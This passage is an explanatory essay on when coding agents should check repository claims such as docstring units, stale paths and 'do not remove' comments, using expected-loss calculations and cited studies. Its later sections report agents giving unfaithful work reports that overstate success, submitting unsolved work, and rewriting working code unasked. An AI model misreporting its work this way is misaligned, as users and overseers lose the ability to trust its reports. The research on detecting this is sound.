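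Unlike those models, a coding agent can run the function. Zhang and colleagues tested something similar by adding a trusted record that settled the question, and the six models in the first table then chose correctly at least 96.8% of the time. However, their record was a sentence in a prompt, and no comment beside it supported the other answer. None of these studies tested whether a false comment can still change an agent's conclusion after the agent has seen the result of running the code.

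## When to check a claim before acting on it

An agent can usually settle the timeout's unit by reading or running the function, but if it checked every claim this way it would have little time left for the task. A check that always gives the right answer is worth doing when:

chance that the claim is wrong × loss from acting on it > cost of the check

An agent that had read only the docstring was 86% sure that the unit was milliseconds, which leaves a one-in-seven chance of a mistake. Suppose a check takes two minutes. If a mistake would waste two hours, the expected loss from acting without a check is 17 minutes, so the agent should check. If a mistake would waste ten minutes, the expected loss is 1.4 minutes, so the agent should write 60000 without checking. The two options break even when a mistake would waste about 14 minutes.

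This assumes that an agent that doesn't check must act on the claim, but it could also act as if the claim were false. Suppose that writing 60000 when the unit is seconds wastes two hours, and that writing 60 when the unit is milliseconds wastes ten minutes, because the program fails at once and somebody notices. The expected loss is then 17 minutes for 60000 and 8.6 minutes for 60. An agent that couldn't check should write 60, even though it thinks milliseconds are more likely. A perfect check would therefore save it 8.6 minutes, not 17. A check saves nothing if no result would change what the agent does.

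### Imperfect checks and permanent mistakes

Most checks miss some errors. Suppose that trusting a wrong docstring or rejecting a correct one would waste two hours, and the agent checks the docstring against the README instead of the function. If there is an 80% chance that the README's author copied the docstring, the README would contradict a wrong docstring only 17% of the time, and a correct one 2% of the time. Switching to seconds whenever the two disagree would lower the agent's expected loss from 17.1 minutes to 16.3. Reading the README would save about 50 seconds on average, while reading the function would save the full 17 minutes.

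As the possible loss grows, the agent needs to be more certain before it can skip even a quick check:

| Loss if the claim is wrong | Belief needed to skip a perfect two-minute check |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 98.3% |
| 40 hours | 99.92% |
| 1,000 hours | 99.997% |

Nobody can estimate a comment's reliability precisely enough to use the last two rows. When a mistake would be that serious, the agent should check the claim, however reliable it thinks the comment is.

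The agent should also try to make a mistake easier to repair. Suppose a README states that nothing uses a certain database table any more. The agent is 99% sure this is true, but if it's wrong, deleting the table would create 1,000 hours of work. The expected loss is ten hours. A code search that would expose the mistake 90% of the time lowers it to one hour. A ten-minute backup that makes the mistake repairable in an hour lowers it to less than a minute.

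Woodard argues in *Why Double-Check?*, against some other philosophers, that people can have good reasons to investigate something they already know, such as becoming more certain or protecting themselves against a different source of error. In one example, a student solves an equation, gets x = 15, and then substitutes 15 into the original equation. This can expose a slip that the student might repeat by redoing the same steps. Similarly, an agent that has read a function should prefer running it to reading it again. Woodard accepts that further checking eventually becomes irrational. This happens when the remaining expected harm from an error is too small to justify the effort of another check.

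### What each check can reveal

These are the main checks open to a coding agent, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Check | Typical cost | What it can reveal | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the named file or function | Seconds | Whether the name still exists | What the code does |
| Read the code | Seconds to minutes | How the code handles the cases the agent follows | What the authors intended; settings outside the repository |
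| Read the history of the line | A few commands | What changed, in what order, and sometimes why | Reasons that nobody wrote down |
| Run a test whose result depends on the claim | Minutes, or longer if the project is hard to set up | What the code does with the inputs tried | Other inputs; what the authors intended |
| Ask a person | Minutes of their time, and perhaps hours of waiting | Intentions, and facts about the outside world | Whatever the person has forgotten or never knew |

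The agent should start with the easiest check that could change its decision, which isn't always the first one listed. For example, searching for "timeout" can't show which unit the parameter uses, because its name is the same either way. The commit history is most useful for answering a specific question. The norm-checking tool by He and colleagues distinguishes between finding nothing in the history and having a missing or incomplete history. This distinction matters because agents often work on copies of a repository that contain only the latest commits, and finding no explanation in such a copy is almost no evidence that none exists.

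Asking a person a question takes their time. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose that agents weigh the expected benefit of a question against the effort of answering it. They criticise fixed confidence thresholds, which need adjusting for each kind of task, and approaches that ignore how much is at stake. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which an agent has incomplete records and a person holds the missing facts. Only a few of those facts would change the best plan, and a good agent has to ask about those.

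### Five claims

#### A path in an instruction file

At the end of Ghimire and Damian's study, about 1% of the paths in instruction files were out of date. If an outdated path leads to two extra tool calls, using a path without checking it adds an average of 0.02 calls, while looking for the folder first adds one. The agent should use the path directly, since using it will also show whether it is still correct.

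An agent can safely use a path without checking it first only if it notices when the path fails, and the agents testing pyflow often got no error when their command ran no tests. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest treating "no tests ran" as a failure and using a shell setting, pipefail, that keeps a failed command from looking successful when its output goes to another program. Pipefail doesn't help if the agent hides the error message. The harness could also check whether every path in the instruction file exists when it loads the file, which would take almost no time. Somebody would still have to judge the results, because a line may name a folder that the agent is supposed to create. Mehtiyev and colleagues haven't tested any of these safeguards.

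#### A unit in a docstring

To check a timeout's unit, the agent should first read the function's body. If the function multiplies the value by 1,000 before passing it to a routine that expects milliseconds, the unit is seconds and the agent needs no further check. If the function passes the value unchanged to an unfamiliar library, the agent can call the function with timeout=2 on a server that never answers. Two seconds is easy to tell from two milliseconds, and the test takes much less time than one with timeout=30.

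A project can make this check easier. Gao and Chen suggest documentation that agents can execute, such as examples that run as tests. If a docstring included an example that measures the wait, the agent could check the unit with one command.

#### A root cause proposed in an issue

Someone who reports a bug usually sees the symptom and guesses at the cause. Even a stack trace, the list of function calls in progress when a program failed, may point to the wrong place, because the file it names is usually the one that detected the failure, not the one that caused it. *Inquest* (2026) used 26,544 real incidents to test an agent that looks for faulty files. The agent's first choice was correct, meaning that the eventual fix changed that file, in 66.5% of reports with a stack trace and 70.8% of reports with neither a trace nor a recognisable log message.

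The usual check is to make the change and see whether the failure disappears, but a change that only hides the symptom also passes this check. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 12 simple repair tasks that no agent had solved. The best agents found the right file in all 12, but in ten they either repaired a symptom instead of its cause or misjudged how much to change. The repairs passed the agents' own tests. In one task, a figure saved with the Matplotlib plotting library doubled in resolution when reopened on certain Macs. An agent adjusted the display code in four files, while the correct fix changed three lines of the code that saves the figure.

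To test a proposed cause, the agent needs a prediction that the rival explanations don't share. The saved data should already contain the wrong resolution if the saving code is at fault, but not if the display code is. Inspecting the data before anything displays it would distinguish the two explanations and take far less time than repairing the wrong files.

#### A test name

Reading a test's assertion takes a few seconds, so the agent should always do it before relying on the test's name. It should also confirm that the test runs, because the project may have configured its test tool to skip it. Breaking the code on purpose to see whether the test fails takes longer, so it is worth doing mainly when the agent relies on the test to catch mistakes in its own work and no other test covers the same behaviour.

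#### A comment saying "do not remove"

Suppose a line of code appears to do nothing, and a comment above it reads "do not remove". The reason may be a customer's old software or a fault in a particular machine, and it may not be recorded in the repository. An agent that searches the code and its history and finds no reason therefore has little evidence that the line is safe to remove.

For example, suppose the agent starts out 70% sure that the project still needs the line. The agent has a 60% chance of finding no reason for the line if the project does need it, because many reasons lie outside the repository, and a 95% chance if the project doesn't. Finding no reason has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.95, or 0.63, which lowers the agent's belief only to 60%. These figures are invented, but the ratio will be close to 1 whenever reasons often go unrecorded. By contrast, if a thorough search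 for a function that should be in the repository finds nothing, the function almost certainly isn't there.

Deleting the line and running the tests may not help much either. Charoosaei and colleagues found a ratio of only about 1.3 for the passing test runs they studied in pandas, and a line that guards against a rare hardware fault may have no test at all.

Leaving the line alone also has the smaller expected loss. An unnecessary line might waste a minute of a later reader's time. If deleting a necessary one would waste eight hours, even a 5% chance that it is necessary gives an expected loss of 24 minutes. The agent should keep the line unless it finds positive evidence that the reason for it has gone, as Sun and colleagues did for their Linux kernel patch. Without such evidence, it should ask somebody who might know, and leave the line in place if nobody answers.

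### Telling the user about a mismatch

When an agent works around a false claim without mentioning it, the claim stays in the repository for the next reader. If a stale path adds two tool calls to each session, a hundred sessions will waste 200 calls on something one edit could fix. And if an agent runs the function and writes the correct value of 60 but doesn't report that the docstring is wrong, a less careful colleague may trust the docstring and write 60000.

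The final reply should give the false claim, its location, the evidence against it, and what the agent did instead. For the timeout, the agent could report that the docstring gives the unit as milliseconds, that a call with timeout=2 waited two seconds, and that it therefore wrote 60 and left the docstring unchanged. It could then propose a corrected line. Proposing the edit is usually better than making it unasked, because the agent may be wrong about whether the code or the claim should change. In Xu and Wu's study, Codex made this mistake when it rewrote working code to match the instruction files.

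Agents rarely reported the stale paths that Mehtiyev and colleagues tested, though they sometimes reported other problems. In 22 of its 120 runs on aghub, Haiku pointed out other outdated parts of the instruction file in its final reply, often adding that it had left them alone because they weren't part of the bug. Simply asking agents to report conflicts seems to help, as it did in Xu and Wu's experiment. Users could learn to skip long lists of trivial mismatches, so an agent should start with any mismatches that affected its work or could cause serious mistakes.

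An agent's report on its own work is also a claim that people and later agents may rely on. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real sessions and found that 37.24% contained at least one statement that the agent's records contradicted or didn't support. In a separate group of cases, where users had challenged a statement and the agent had admitted the problem, the most common type was overstated success. One agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because every command began with a comment and the agent's code discarded commands that began that way.

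Dealing with such a statement took, on average, 4.3 more user messages and 12.71 minutes of the agent's time, not counting the time the user spent reading and thinking. These are only the cases that somebody noticed, so they may not be typical.

The fact that an agent submitted its work may carry no information about whether the work succeeded. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a model that submitted work in every trial but had solved the task in only 44% of them. Its submissions had a likelihood ratio of 1 because it submitted whether or not it had solved the task. A report that "the call waited two seconds" is more useful than one that "the timeout now works", because the reader can repeat the test.

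### Scoring an agent's trust

To measure whether an agent gives claims the right weight, researchers could plant true and false claims in a repository and record where each one came from. For example, some docstrings would come from whoever wrote the function and others from someone who copied older text. The researchers would ask the agent how likely each claim is to be true, before and after it checks. Asking about a claim could itself make the agent suspicious, so in separate runs they would give it ordinary tasks and record which claims it checks.

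The Brier score measures the accuracy of the stated probabilities. For each claim, it takes the difference between the agent's probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false) and squares it. The score is the average over all the claims, and lower is better. Suppose an agent gives probabilities of 0.86 and 0.20 to two false claims, and 0.95 and 0.40 to two true ones:

(0.86² + 0.20² + 0.05² + 0.60²) / 4 = (0.740 + 0.040 + 0.003 + 0.360) / 4 = 0.29

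This agent did worse than one that always answered 0.50, which would score 0.25. Most of its penalty comes from one false claim that it trusted and one true claim that it doubted. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) explains that agents get the best expected Brier score by reporting their actual confidence. It treats a refusal on its four-choice questions as a random answer with 25% confidence, so that models can't improve their scores by skipping hard questions. The equivalent for a true-or-false claim would be 50%.

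Checks of an agent's probabilities should test whether they separate correct answers from incorrect ones, as well as whether they are right on average. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares a code reviewer that gives every submission 70% confidence with one that gives correct submissions 95% and incorrect ones 30%. If 70% of submissions are correct, the first reviewer is right on average, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which submissions to trust. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21, while the second reviewer's is 0.03.

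Researchers should also count false trust and false doubt separately. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) measures overconfidence by averaging confidence minus outcome. This shows whether an agent is overconfident or underconfident on average, but opposite errors can cancel out. An agent that is 90% sure of a false claim and 10% sure of a true one has an average gap of zero. Separate counts would also reveal the blanket scepticism that some prompts produce, which reduces false trust but increases false doubt.

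The share of planted claims that are true affects an agent's test score. If 80% are true, an agent that gives every claim a 0.80 probability of being true gets a Brier score of 0.16 without reading anything. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) therefore also reports a skill score, which measures improvement over such a constant guess. If most of the planted claims were false, a suspicious agent would do well on the test but badly in ordinary projects.

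Some benchmarks from 2026 come close to this design. *CRJudgeBench*, for example, contains 1,199 expert-checked code review comments, 764 trustworthy and 435 not. The best system judged 76.6% of 359 test comments correctly, and the general-purpose model GLM-5.3 about 70.5%. If the test comments have the same mix as the full set, calling every comment trustworthy would score about 64%. But a judgment made with 51% confidence counts the same toward accuracy as one made with 99%.

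The track-record experiment by Zhang and colleagues also comes close, but its cases are short texts rather than working repositories. Mehtiyev and colleagues used real projects but recorded what the agents did, not how sure the agents were. Xu and Wu's projects contain only outdated conventions, so an agent that always distrusted the instruction file would do perfectly.

### Simple rules and the full calculation

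An agent may not be able to work out probabilities and losses for every comment it reads, but a simple rule often does just as well. Suppose an agent meets 100 claims, each 86% likely to be true, and can check any of them in two minutes. A mistake would waste ten minutes for 80 of the claims and two hours for the other 20.

| Policy | Time spent checking | Expected loss from mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
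| Never check | 0 minutes | 457 minutes | 457 minutes |
| Always check | 200 minutes | 0 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Check if belief is below 80% | 0 minutes | 457 minutes | 457 minutes |
| Check if belief is below 90% | 200 minutes | 0 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Check if a mistake would cost over 15 minutes | 40 minutes | 114 minutes | 154 minutes |
| Full calculation | 40 minutes | 114 minutes | 154 minutes |

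The rule based on loss matches the full calculation, although it doesn't use the probabilities. The rules based on belief do worse because they treat claims about a variable name and claims about a payment system alike.

The full calculation is useful when a check is slow. If a check takes 30 minutes and a mistake would waste two hours, checking saves time on average only if the chance of error is above 25%. The agent should then act on the docstring, which has a 14% chance of being wrong, but check a guess in an issue thread that has a 40% chance of being wrong. For most other claims, three rules would probably be enough: always check before doing something permanent, act without checking when a mistake would be obvious and easy to fix, and check when a mistake could stay hidden and do real damage.

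*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether models can do the full calculation. In one task, one of three boxes held a prize. The model could choose a box at once or first open one to check it, which reduced the value of the prize. When the prompt included the probability for each box, the small model Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 94% of cases, against 23% without the probabilities. This shows that even a small model can do the reasoning when it has those numbers, though the comparison is a little unfair because nobody can find the best strategy without them.

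A more realistic task involved reading data files in unknown formats. Without estimates of the likely format, the model always tested something before running its code, even when running the code would have revealed the format using fewer resources. It still did this after training that rewarded it for using fewer resources. When a small program estimated the format from the file's name, the model adjusted its choices to the resources each option required, but the estimates raised its average reward after training only from 0.259 to 0.268.

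A model's own confidence is a poor estimate of how likely a claim is to be true. When Ding and colleagues asked a model how sure it was of its answers to factual questions, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points. Adjusting the stated confidence against past results reduced the gap to 3 points. A similar adjustment helped less in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, where the corrected probabilities were hardly better than assuming the average success rate for every program. For claims in a repository, measured error rates for each kind of artifact would probably be a better starting point than the model's stated confidence.
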